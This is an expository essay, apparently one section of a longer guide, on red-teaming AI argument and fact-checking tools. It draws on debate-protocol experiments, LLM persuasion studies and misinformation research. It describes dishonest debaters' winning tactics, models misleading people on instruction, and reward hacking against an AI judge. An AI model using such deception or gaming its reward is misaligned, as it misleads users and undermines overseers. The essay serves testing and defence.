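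Training against a judge puts it under much more pressure than picking from twenty drafts does. Google DeepMind researchers trained models on mathematics with rewards from an AI judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The rewards kept rising, but true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. A developer who had checked the judge only early in training would have thought it reliable. Training the models to debate each other could reduce the problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that the problem is structural when a model trains on its own verdicts about answers it has been shown.

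### The dishonest side in OpenAI's debates

Some of the first people to search for the best lie in this way worked at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes their experiments. They wanted rules of debate that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts, in the hope that the same rules would later work for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In the debates, one person honestly defended the right answer to a physics question, another knowingly defended a worse answer, and a human judge who understood less physics had to choose between them. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

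The team began with something close to an average-case test. Debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. The workers rushed, so the team switched to very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably.

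Beating a baseline by a few points now seemed the wrong goal. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, and wanted everyone involved to feel that lying put a debater at a fundamental disadvantage. When a set of rules seemed to hold, the plan was to attack it harder, with more debates, harder questions, outside red teams or a bounty. When the rules failed, the team worked out why and changed them. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list the main failures and repairs, including these:

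| What dishonest debaters did | What the designers changed |
|---|---|
| Evaded questions and steered away from weak points | Debaters state short claims, and each round narrows to one disputed claim |
| Used a vague term, then gave it whichever meaning suited them | Debaters can question a copy of their opponent saved from earlier in the debate |
| Made true claims that together misled the judge | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
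| Kept returning to the same question | Debaters pay part of their score to choose what to discuss next |

The second failure came up in a debate about an iceberg, when a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice plus the air inside it in one part of the argument and only the ice in another. The saved copy has no information about which part the opponent means to attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. It has to commit to one or contradict itself. Human debaters can't be copied, so when one's answer seemed to have shifted, the players went back to the earlier round, settled the meaning and continued from there.

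The team had changed the rules in response to earlier failures, but they had no fix for another one. Barnes was playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes, and was confident that the dishonest answer was wrong because it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but couldn't find the flaw in the argument for it. In later debates, dishonest debaters could often produce long arguments with a fatal error that neither side could locate. A judge who checks any one step of such an argument will almost always find it sound, just as in an honest argument of the same length. The team had hoped that an honest debater could lead a judge to the flaw in an argument of almost any size, but Barnes and Christiano now called that hope "overly optimistic".

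The evidence for it is informal. Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that the team had not robustly shown the problem by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and judged that someone could get good at them with practice. The team had also chosen questions that confuse smart, attentive judges, so we can't infer from its failures how often debate would go wrong on ordinary questions. But a designer looking for the worst case needs only one reliable way to win dishonestly. The original plan, which used a crowd of online judges, would have produced an accuracy figure but much less understanding of how the liars won.

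### Persuaders with money at stake

The quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people more than paid humans did gives firmer numbers. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment as Liu and colleagues. The researchers ran it in February 2025 and paid each participant £5 for finishing. The most persuasive persuaders and the most accurate quiz takers earned £10 more. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. Half of the rest faced a human persuader, and the other half faced Claude.

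Persuaders knew the right answers to the trivia questions and to the "illusion" questions, in which the wrong option was made up, such as a civilisation that never existed. For forecasts, they saw only the recent trend. The two partners had up to three minutes per question and were told to write at least two messages each.

| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
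|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone scored 70.2%. An honest human persuader therefore added 7.8 points and a dishonest one took away 7.8, for a balance of zero. Claude added 12.2 points and took away 15.1, for a balance of −2.9, which is within the margin of error. The slight lean towards falsehood may also come from the scale. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that people who start at 70% have less room to improve than to get worse, and in log-odds Claude's two effects are almost equal, at 0.69 for right answers and 0.65 for wrong ones. Compared with no persuader, both humans and Claude were close to symmetric weapons, and Claude was the more powerful one.

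A second experiment used DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with an honest DeepSeek and 57.8% with a dishonest one. The dishonest model therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as the honest one raised it, though the higher starting point left even less room for improvement. On the types of question that both experiments used, DeepSeek got people to accept wrong answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders in the first experiment. There was no clear difference for right answers. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because people weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments.

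The models' advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human persuader, but this lead fell by about a point per question, to about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and fell at nearly the same rate, while the human persuaders' success rate held steady. Almost all the decline came from deceptive attempts. Claude lost about 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers and showed no significant loss when it argued for right ones.

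Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that people learned to distrust the models after catching them lying. When a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's attempt to mislead them, agreement with Claude on later questions dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Agreement with human persuaders hardly changed after a similar experience. The analysis was exploratory, and people who resist one lie may just be harder to persuade. Still, a test that averages over ten lies may underestimate the effect of the first, and most readers see a given article only once. The persuaders in this quiz also lied about half the time, which gave people unusually good opportunities to notice.

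These persuaders had serious limits as a red team for a reasoning tool. They had money at stake, but they couldn't choose which falsehood to defend, had no training, and had little reason to think hard if they didn't expect to win a bonus. They wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. People with more time, better pay and a tool to help them would probably have misled more quiz takers. The models' safety training didn't stop them from misleading people when the researchers told them to, so a builder can't assume that a tool based on such a model will refuse to help a liar.

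### Novices don't know which lies will work

*Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) gives reason to doubt that letting ordinary volunteers pick their own lies would correct for all this. In the study, 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos, one about a real *New York Times* story and one about a story they had made up. They could earn $10 for each video that a viewer believed. The students then predicted how many viewers would believe each video, and 193 people watched the videos online and judged them.

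| | Students' prediction | Viewers who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| True videos | 67% | 56% |
| False videos | 51% | 52% |

The students expected true videos to lead false ones by 16 points, but the actual lead was 4. Their average prediction for false videos was almost exactly right, but students who expected their false video to do well did no better than those who expected it to fail. For true videos, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 2.4 more points of belief.

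Even if it were free to choose any of the factory's ten stories, a team like this would pick more or less at random. It would convince 39% of readers on average, and the tester would report a balance near +11. That figure reflects the tool's average case, while its worst case is −25.

Novices may also choose not to lie. In another experiment, 276 students chose whether to lie or tell the truth in a video. When a believed lie paid $20 and a believed truth paid $10, 67% chose the truth. At the belief rates in the table, a lie would have earned them about $10.40 on average and the truth $5.60. When the payments didn't depend on convincing anyone, only 18% told the truth. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that people often stay honest because they think honesty persuades better.

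That can't be the whole explanation. By the students' own average predictions, a lie was worth $10.20 and the truth only $6.70, so they should have lied anyway. To account for the choices, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia also assume that people dislike risk and are moderately averse to lying. The cause hardly matters to a tester, because either one produces a half-hearted team. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to written arguments, because a reader can examine an article's evidence, while viewers had little to go on except how a student spoke and looked.

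### Setting up the test

In August 2020, OpenAI's debate team looked for more skilled deceivers. Barnes posted a call titled *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which asked for people who knew physics well, were very good at argument and deception, and believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They had to be ruthless in the debates but cooperative in working out the rules of the test. That combination is worth copying, because a deceiver who hides how a trick works doesn't much help the person who has to fix the tool.

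Barnes also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. That comes to over 40 hours of practice and about $1,200 each. The deceivers were at first volunteers, with prizes held in reserve. This suited the team's aim of finding out whether a well-trained honest debater could win, but a builder estimating a tool's balance needs to treat the two sides equally.

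The simplest way is to recruit one pool of writers and randomly assign them to four teams, one for each cell of the balance table (honest with the tool, honest without it, deceptive with the tool and deceptive without it). Every team gets the same hours, practice and access to ordinary search engines and chatbots.

The tester should pay deceivers a fair hourly wage, plus a bonus for each reader who ends up believing the side they were assigned. A single prize for the best writer, like the quiz's bonuses, gives most people little reason to keep trying. After the scores are in, the tester should also pay deceivers for a clear account of what worked.

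Deceivers need to know the tool at least as well as a dedicated user would after some months. Barnes gave them the full rules, the plan of the experiment and tips for debaters. For an argument assistant, the equivalent would be its documentation, a list of what it checks for, and unlimited use. If the tool does well only while liars don't know how it works, the result will no longer hold once they learn. How quickly they would learn after release, and how much effort it would take, is a separate question.

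Because novices can't predict which lies will work, every team should be able to try drafts on sample readers. But the final score has to come from new readers, just as testers recheck the worst pairs in a matched test. If a team tries 20 drafts on 50 readers each, and each draft would convince exactly 45% of the public, the best-scoring draft will appear to convince about 58% by luck alone. The false claims should also be ones that won't harm readers who believe them for an hour. Schoenegger and colleagues told their participants afterwards who their partner had been and gave them the correct answers to every question except the forecasts, whose outcomes were still unknown.

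Barnes planned a small pilot first, expecting the early deceivers to find flaws in the experiment unrelated to debate. For example, a deceiver might discover that readers who skim always choose the longer text. Testers should fix such flaws before they start counting results.

They should also decide in advance when to stop, because a builder may otherwise be tempted to stop while the results still favor the tool. They could end after a fixed number of hours, and extend the test if the best lie was still improving in the last quarter of that time. A test in which every lie fails is weaker evidence than it looks. If none of 60 independent attempts misleads more than, say, half of the readers, the true success rate could still be as high as 5% per attempt. At that rate, a deceiver who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

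Testers should publish the average and worst-case balance, how the best lie improved with hours of work, and the number of attempts. They should also report who the deceivers were, what they earned and how long they practised. They should send the details of a successful deception to the tool's builder first, since publishing them before the builder fixes the tool would help other liars.

### Whether the results depend on who was hired

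One objection to this test is that it measures the deceivers' skill as much as the tool. A builder who wanted a flattering result could hire students for an afternoon, and a rival who wanted a poor one could hire professional propagandists.

The objection is correct, but it matters mainly when a team finds nothing. If a team finds a lie that the tool makes much more convincing, the weakness is real regardless of who found it. Finding nothing shows only that people with that skill and that much time didn't succeed. A red team's results therefore give only a minimum for the harm a deceiver could do.

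Testers can make the minimum more informative by hiring deceivers at several levels of skill. Suppose the worst-case balance is +5 with novices, −5 with trained debaters and −20 with professionals. This trend suggests that deceivers more skilled than any in the test would lower the balance further. If the balance is about the same for all three groups, the choice of team matters much less.

Experienced people are not hard to find. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) notes that many studies of AI persuasion compare models with weak human opponents, and instead sets Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates. Researchers hired half of New York University's debate team for the experiments described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. The deceivers should also have a current AI model,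 because anyone who misuses the tool after release will have one.

Testers should also recruit readers who resemble the tool's eventual audience, because the same deceivers might fail with careful readers and succeed with hurried ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate between strong AI models worked better than one-sided advice only if the weaker model judging it was above a certain level of ability.

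Hiring more people can't completely remove the problem. Barnes told Filan that failed attempts to break a set of rules would be weak assurance, and hoped to add principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy. One such argument supports questioning a saved copy of a debater, and it doesn't depend on how clever the debater is. A similar argument applies to some features of a reasoning tool. A citation checker that opens every source and compares the wording will catch an invented quotation whether a student or a professional wrote it. It won't catch the factory's use of a sound study of fish in a different river, so paid deceivers should spend their time on that kind of deception.

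## Measuring whether users tell true from false better

Psychologists who study misinformation test readers rather than arguers. They show people true and false claims, give some of them a tool, and compare how well the two groups tell the true claims from the false ones. In the factory example, they would test whether the tool helps readers judge articles about the river more accurately, not just count how many readers blame the heatwave.

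When belief in a falsehood falls, people may have learned to recognise it, or they may have become more suspicious of everything. A news app that put "This may be false" above every story would reduce belief in the true stories as well as the false ones. A chatbot that explains every claim in a calm, confident voice could instead make people more trusting of everything.

Researchers have often overlooked the need to test true claims as well as false ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, describe an experiment in which people watched a short video about a manipulative technique and then tried to name the technique in a new statement. They did better than people who hadn't seen the video. But every statement was manipulative, so the experiment couldn't show whether the video also made people see manipulation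 in honest statements. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, warn that an intervention that passes a test using only false items can do more harm than good if it also makes people doubt true news, because people see far more true news than false. They add that some disinformation campaigns may aim to create general distrust rather than belief in any particular lie.

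### Discernment and response bias

Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two explanations. An operator who reports every flicker on the screen will catch all the planes but raise many false alarms. Catching more planes is evidence of skill only if the false alarms don't increase to match.

Let H be the share of true claims that readers believe, and F the share of false claims that they believe. The theory measures discernment with a number written d′ ("d-prime"), and response bias with a number written c:

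d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. As with log-odds, the same change in share moves z more when the share is near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10.

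The formulas assume that each claim strikes a reader as more or less plausible, and that the reader believes every claim above some threshold. True claims seem more plausible on average than false ones, but plausibility varies within each group, so their bell curves overlap. The distance between the middles of the curves is d′, and a reader who can only guess has a d′ of zero. The distance from the point halfway between the middles to the reader's threshold is c, which is positive if the reader leans towards doubt and negative if the reader leans towards belief.

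Here are two invented tools:

| | True claims believed (H) | False claims believed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Tool A | 37% | 20% | 0.51 | +0.59 |
| Tool B | 75% | 40% | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Tool A halves belief in false claims but doesn't change d′. Readers could have got the same result without the tool by deciding to be harder to convince.

Tool B nearly doubles d′ but leaves belief in false claims at 40%, so a test with only false claims would show no benefit. Given a random pair of one true and one false claim, readers would find the true one more plausible about 64% of the time without a tool and about 74% of the time with tool B. Belief in false claims stayed the same only because readers also became a little more trusting. With the same d′ and no lean toward believing or disbelieving, they would believe 68% of true claims and 32% of false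 ones.

The change in d′ is the differential balance measured on the z scale. Tool A scores 0 on this scale and tool B scores +0.42. In percentage points, they score −3 and +15.

### How common false claims are

Most tests use about as many false claims as true ones, but most of what people ordinarily read is true. The table below shows how many judgements would be correct with each mix of claims.

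| | Half of claims true | 95% of claims true |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 60% |
| Tool A | 58.5% | 39% |
| Tool B | 67.5% | 74% |

The right-hand column shows how often readers are right overall, weighting their accuracy on true and false claims by how common each kind is. With tool A, readers believe 37% of true claims and reject 80% of false ones, so they are right in 0.95 × 37% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 39% of cases. Tool A seemed almost harmless in the balanced test, but when 95% of claims are true, it prevents about 220 true beliefs and only 10 false ones per 1,000 claims.

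Tool A could still be worth having if one false belief did more harm than 22 true beliefs did good. That might be true of messages asking for bank details, and a spam folder also contains far fewer true claims. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error and to register that decision before running the experiment. A builder should do the same with the expected share of true claims. Changing either number can reverse the verdict on the same data, so a builder who chooses them after the experiment can justify almost any tool.

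### Difference scores against d′

Psychologists broadly agree that a test needs both true and false claims, but they disagree about how to score it. Guay and colleagues recommend a difference score, which is the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. A tool's differential balance is its effect on this score.

Higham and colleagues object that the difference also depends on how people use the rating scale. They calculated what would happen if readers with a d′ of exactly 1 rated claims from 1 to 7 in three different styles:

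| How readers use the scale | Average for true claims minus average for false ones |
|---|---|
| The whole scale, with no lean | 1.00 |
| Mostly low ratings | 1.18 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s | 2.18 |

A tool that only made people more decisive could therefore appear to double their discernment. Higham and colleagues prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a random true claim above a random false one, with ties counting as half. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, and it varied by less than 0.02 across the three styles.

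They then applied it to real data from Bad News, an online game meant to protect players against fake news. About 1,200 people had rated nine social media posts, seven of them fake, before and after playing. Ratings fell for both kinds of post but further for the fake ones, so the game had improved discernment as measured by the difference score. But the AUC rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, while a measure of response bias shifted clearly towards suspicion.

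Yes-or-no answers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose very trusting readers believe 98% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a difference of 38 points. If a tool makes them warier without improving d′, they might believe 82% of true claims and 18% of false ones. The difference would rise to 64 points, although the readers would be no better at telling true claims from false ones.

The 64 points do, however, reflect accuracy when half the claims are true, because the share of correct judgements is then (1 + H − F)/2. On that mix, the warier readers would be right in 82% of cases instead of 69%. If 95% of claims were true, their wariness would lower their accuracy from 95% to 82%. The difference score therefore suits a builder who expects users to meet equal numbers of true and false claims. For other builders, a safer approach is to use d′ to learn whether readers' ability changed,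 and then work out accuracy for the expected mix.

Publishing H and F themselves lets other people do either calculation. Guay and colleagues also tell researchers to look at true and false claims separately after calculating the difference, which would have shown the problem with tool A.

The d′ formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, a change in suspicion can look like a change in discernment. The formula also fails when a reader believes all or none of the claims of one kind, because z is then infinite. This happens often when each person judges only four claims of each kind. To avoid it, testers can pool the answers in a statistical model or add half an answer to each count. Detecting an improvement as large as tool B's takes roughly 300 independent answers in each of the four cells, but an improvement of 0.1 takes about 5,000.

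The dispute over games like Bad News has continued. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people, using the kind of method the critics had asked for. They found that such games and videos improve discernment without making people more suspicious. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as fake posts that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments would not correct it. An independent team that collected its own data in 2024 found more suspicion and no gain in discernment.

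### How well people do without a tool

A tool's effect depends partly on the mistakes its users already make. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real-world true and false news. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was about 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. This gap is large, at 1.12 standard deviations. True news got the higher average rating in 298 of the 303 comparisons and from about 80% of individual participants.

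People also leaned slightly towards doubt. They were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Many of the papers supplied only average ratings, so Pfänder and Altay used difference scores, but d′ and c led to the same conclusions for the papers with raw data.

People told true headlines from false ones about equally well whether the headlines favored their own side or the other, but they were more suspicious of both true and false headlines that favored the other side. A tool that persuaded people to doubt those headlines would therefore reinforce a habit they already have.

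If readers reject true news slightly more often than they accept false news, and true news is much more common, a builder has more to gain by helping people believe true claims. Many fact-checking products aim only to stop people from believing false ones.

### Fact-checkers that know more about falsehood than truth

An early experiment with an AI fact-checker shows what can happen when a tool recognises only one kind of claim. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, without web search. They asked it about 40 political headlines and showed its answers to some of their 2,159 American participants.

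| GPT-3.5's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The tool's verdicts were correct for 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones, so a test using only false headlines would have made it look accurate. Discernment was measured as the share of true headlines participants believed minus the share of false ones they believed. It was 4.5 points lower among participants who saw the verdicts than among those who saw none. The margin of error ran from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 1, so the tool may have had no effect, but a substantial benefit is very unlikely.

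Both significant changes in belief made readers less accurate. Belief in true headlines that the model labeled false fell by 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it labeled "unsure" rose by 9 points. Readers may have taken "unsure" as a sign that nobody had found anything wrong.

Human fact-checks of the same headlines raised the discernment score by 18 points. Almost all of this gain came from true headlines. The share of participants who believed them rose by 16 points, while belief in false headlines hardly changed. The human fact-checks worked much like tool B. The benefit depended on telling people that true stories were true, which fact-checkers on real platforms seldom do.

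Newer models are much better at telling true headlines from false ones. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, tested two chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with web search. One used left-leaning news sources and took a left-leaning view, and the other used right-leaning sources and took a right-leaning view. The left-leaning bot judged about 90% of both true and false headlines correctly. The right-leaning bot was correct on 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones.

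In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed four with each bot, and rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight. Average trust changed as follows, with the first experiment's figure before the second's:

| The bot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
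| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. The bots' politics made little difference. A bot that seemed politically distant was somewhat less effective at restoring trust in a true headline that was also politically distant, but it reduced trust in false headlines just as well. When they could choose, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives preferred a bot from their own side.

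The row for wrong verdicts is more worrying. On true headlines, wrong verdicts shifted people's beliefs about as much as correct ones. People resisted more when a bot called a false headline true, but they still moved towards believing it. Most of the discernment in these results therefore came from the bots, and users had little of their own to rely on when a bot was wrong.

The experiments also gave the bots an advantage. All the false headlines came from fact-checking websites, and the bots had instructions to cite such websites when possible, so they could often look up the answer. A new rumour that fact-checkers may not have covered yet would be harder. Nobody rated the headlines twice without a bot, so some of the change may come from answering the question again.

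Users also need to tell a tool's good advice from its bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured this across ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging headlines. When an AI disagreed with someone's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. With these rates as H and F, d′ is only 0.43. People also leaned heavily towards keeping their own answer, unlike the people who talked with the news bots.

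Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI judge each case separately, without showing people the AI's advice. A second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree. This procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. Between a fifth and a half of cases needed the second person, so it suits a newsroom or a hospital better than someone reading alone.

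### What remains when the tool is switched off

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks to find out whether using a good fact-checker teaches people to check facts themselves or to rely on the tool. Participants judged captioned news photographs, some real and some generated by AI. A chatbot based on GPT-4o, with web search, tried to talk them out of wrong answers.

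Each participant attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they first judged four items alone, then discussed the same four with the chatbot and judged them again, and finally judged new items alone. This let Rani and colleagues measure accuracy before, during and after each use of the tool.

Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than just before using it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of a session fell over the month, and by week four it was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Nearly all the decline came from fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Participants came to believe more fake items but about as many real ones as before, so d′ fell and they became more trusting.

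This suggests that the tool weakened people's own judgement, but the study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so other explanations are possible. Participants may have grown bored by the third session, or the later fakes may have been harder, since the whole experiment used only 49 items. People may also have done worse at the end of a session because they were tired or had formed a short-lived habit of relying on the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, is therefore a better guide to what they had retained. It was 6.8 points lower in week four than in week zero, with a margin of error from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain. The data give no sign that a month of practice made people more accurate.

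The 21-point gain is also somewhat inflated. Before the study, Rani and colleagues tried the system on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so participants never had to deal with those mistakes as users of a released product would.

The design is still worth copying, with a comparison group added. A test that measures people only while the tool is on can't show whether they have learned to judge claims better or are just relying on the tool. The transcripts also suggest how a tool might teach this skill. Where the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fakes in their unaided judgements at the start of sessions, and where it gave the answer immediately, they tended to do worse. These are correlations from a small study that examined 21 conversational habits, so some could be due to chance. A builder could test them by randomly assigning users to a version that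 asks guiding questions or one that gives the answer immediately.

### Searching online

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) had 80 people check claims with either a search engine or an AI model's explanation. People who used the explanation were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing them one explanation of why the claim might be true and another of why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but wasn't clearly better than the search engine.

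Search engines have problems of their own. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without encouragement to search online first. In all five, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. This result became the paper's title, but the experiments also included true articles. The table gives the change in the share of people who rated an article true, in percentage points:

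| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As in 2, but months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As in 2, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, with browser tracking | +10.7 | +15 | +4 |

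Searching raised belief in both true and false articles, and this was its most consistent effect. The differences between the two increases are small enough to be due to chance, except perhaps in the second experiment.

Based on the second experiment's figures, searching would increase the number of correct judgements only if more than 77% of the articles people looked up were true. The share of true articles may be that high in news in general, but it is probably lower among the articles people look up, because they search when they have doubts. For any tool that people choose to consult, the relevant base rate is the share of true claims among those they bring to it.

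Aslett and colleagues used browser data from the fifth experiment to investigate why searching increased belief in false articles. About 38% of people who searched for information on a false article saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable sites. The researchers didn't randomly assign the search results, so people who got unreliable results may have differed in other ways.

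Search terms seem to be part of the cause. One false article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable outlets don't use. Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for the famine without that word did. More generally, 77% of searches that copied a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

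An AI fact-checker that searches the web could make the same mistake if it pastes the user's claim into its query. A builder can check for this before recruiting readers by running the tool on false claims with distinctive wording and looking at the sources it retrieves.

### Which claims the tester picks

All these scores depend on the claims in the test. Matching true and false claims for initial plausibility makes a comparison fairer, but the tester still has to choose which falsehoods to include. Most of the papers that Pfänder and Altay combined took their false news from fact-checking websites, which choose stories that someone has already shown to be false. Three papers, one of them by Aslett and colleagues, instead collected articles automatically as news outlets published them, and had people judge them within days. In those papers, discernment was lower than average, and people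 leaned towards belief rather than doubt. The general finding that people are too sceptical may therefore partly reflect how researchers chose the news.

A hypothetical example shows how much freedom this gives a tester. Suppose readers believe 60% of true claims, 20% of crude hoaxes and 60% of misleading claims that rest on true statements, and a tool halves belief in the hoaxes but changes nothing else.

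| False claims in the test | d′ without the tool | d′ with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hoaxes | 1.09 | 1.53 | +0.44 |
| Half of each | 0.51 | 0.64 | +0.13 |
| All misleading claims built on true statements | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three results are correct for the claims in the test. A builder could get an impressive number by filling the test with hoaxes, and could do so without meaning to, because hoaxes are the easiest falsehoods to find and label.

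The bottom row describes paltering, as in the factory's article. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) also argues that a measure may work against one type of misinformation and not another. It suggests that paltering may create more false beliefs than "bullshit", its term for statements made with no regard for truth. If so, a test that uses only hoaxes leaves out the type that most needs testing.

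To test for paltering, testers also need to ask readers about the conclusion, such as what killed the fish, after they have read the factory's whole article. If testers instead show the article one sentence at a time and ask whether each sentence is true, readers should answer "yes" every time, and the tool will have no errors to catch.

Aslett and colleagues' method is a good model for the rest of the test. They selected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sources using a preregistered procedure, and sent them to participants within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles at the same time, and their most common verdict on each article became its label. A builder could sample from the claims that users of an early version submit, and report d′ separately for hoaxes, misleading uses of true facts and honest mistakes.

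Having fact-checkers label articles within days of publication costs more than copying headlines from a fact-checking website, and the labels are less certain. The fact-checkers sometimes choose "could not determine", and leaving those articles out makes the test easier than real reading. One remedy is to collect readers' judgments of those articles anyway and score them months later if better evidence turns up.

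## Modelling how adversaries adapt to the tool

Most of the false claims in a test predate the tool, however carefully testers choose them. After release, liars find out what the tool catches and change what they write, and readers change too as they learn how far to trust an article it has approved. On this view, a balance measured before anyone adapts is temporary, and builders should estimate the one that remains after both sides adjust. Economists call that state an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own tactics.

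Trials with paid deceivers show how people adapt, but only at the prices tested and for as long as the trial lasts. A model that uses measurements from such a trial can estimate what would happen if each attempt cost more, or if the deceivers had a hundred times the budget.

### Repeated drafts

Suppose a checker passes 90% of true drafts and 20% of false ones, and articles that pass carry a visible label. In a test with one draft per claim, the pass rate is 70 percentage points higher for true claims. After release, a writer whose draft fails can rewrite it and try again. If each draft's chance of passing is independent of earlier results, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts passes is 1 − 0.8ⁿ for a false claim and 1 − 0.1ⁿ for a true one.

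| Drafts | True claims that get through | False claims that get through | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 63 points |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 33 points |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 11 points |

True claims gain little from extra drafts because most of them pass the first time. If half of all submitted claims are true, an article that earns the label on its first draft has an 82% chance of being true. Once everyone tries up to ten drafts, a labelled article has only a 53% chance. Readers who still trust the label will then believe many false articles, and if they learn to ignore it, honest writers lose the benefit. This can happen even if the checker judges each draft as accurately as before.

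Charging for each draft can restore the gap. If a draft costs $10 and the label is worth $40 to any writer, an honest writer with a 0.9 chance of passing expects to get 0.9 × $40 = $36 from a draft and pays, while a liar with a 0.2 chance expects 0.2 × $40 = $8 and doesn't. But if the label is worth $60 to the liar, each $10 draft brings an expected $12. A failure doesn't change the odds, so the liar has reason to continue until a draft passes. That takes five drafts and $50 on average, compared with about $11 for an honest writer.

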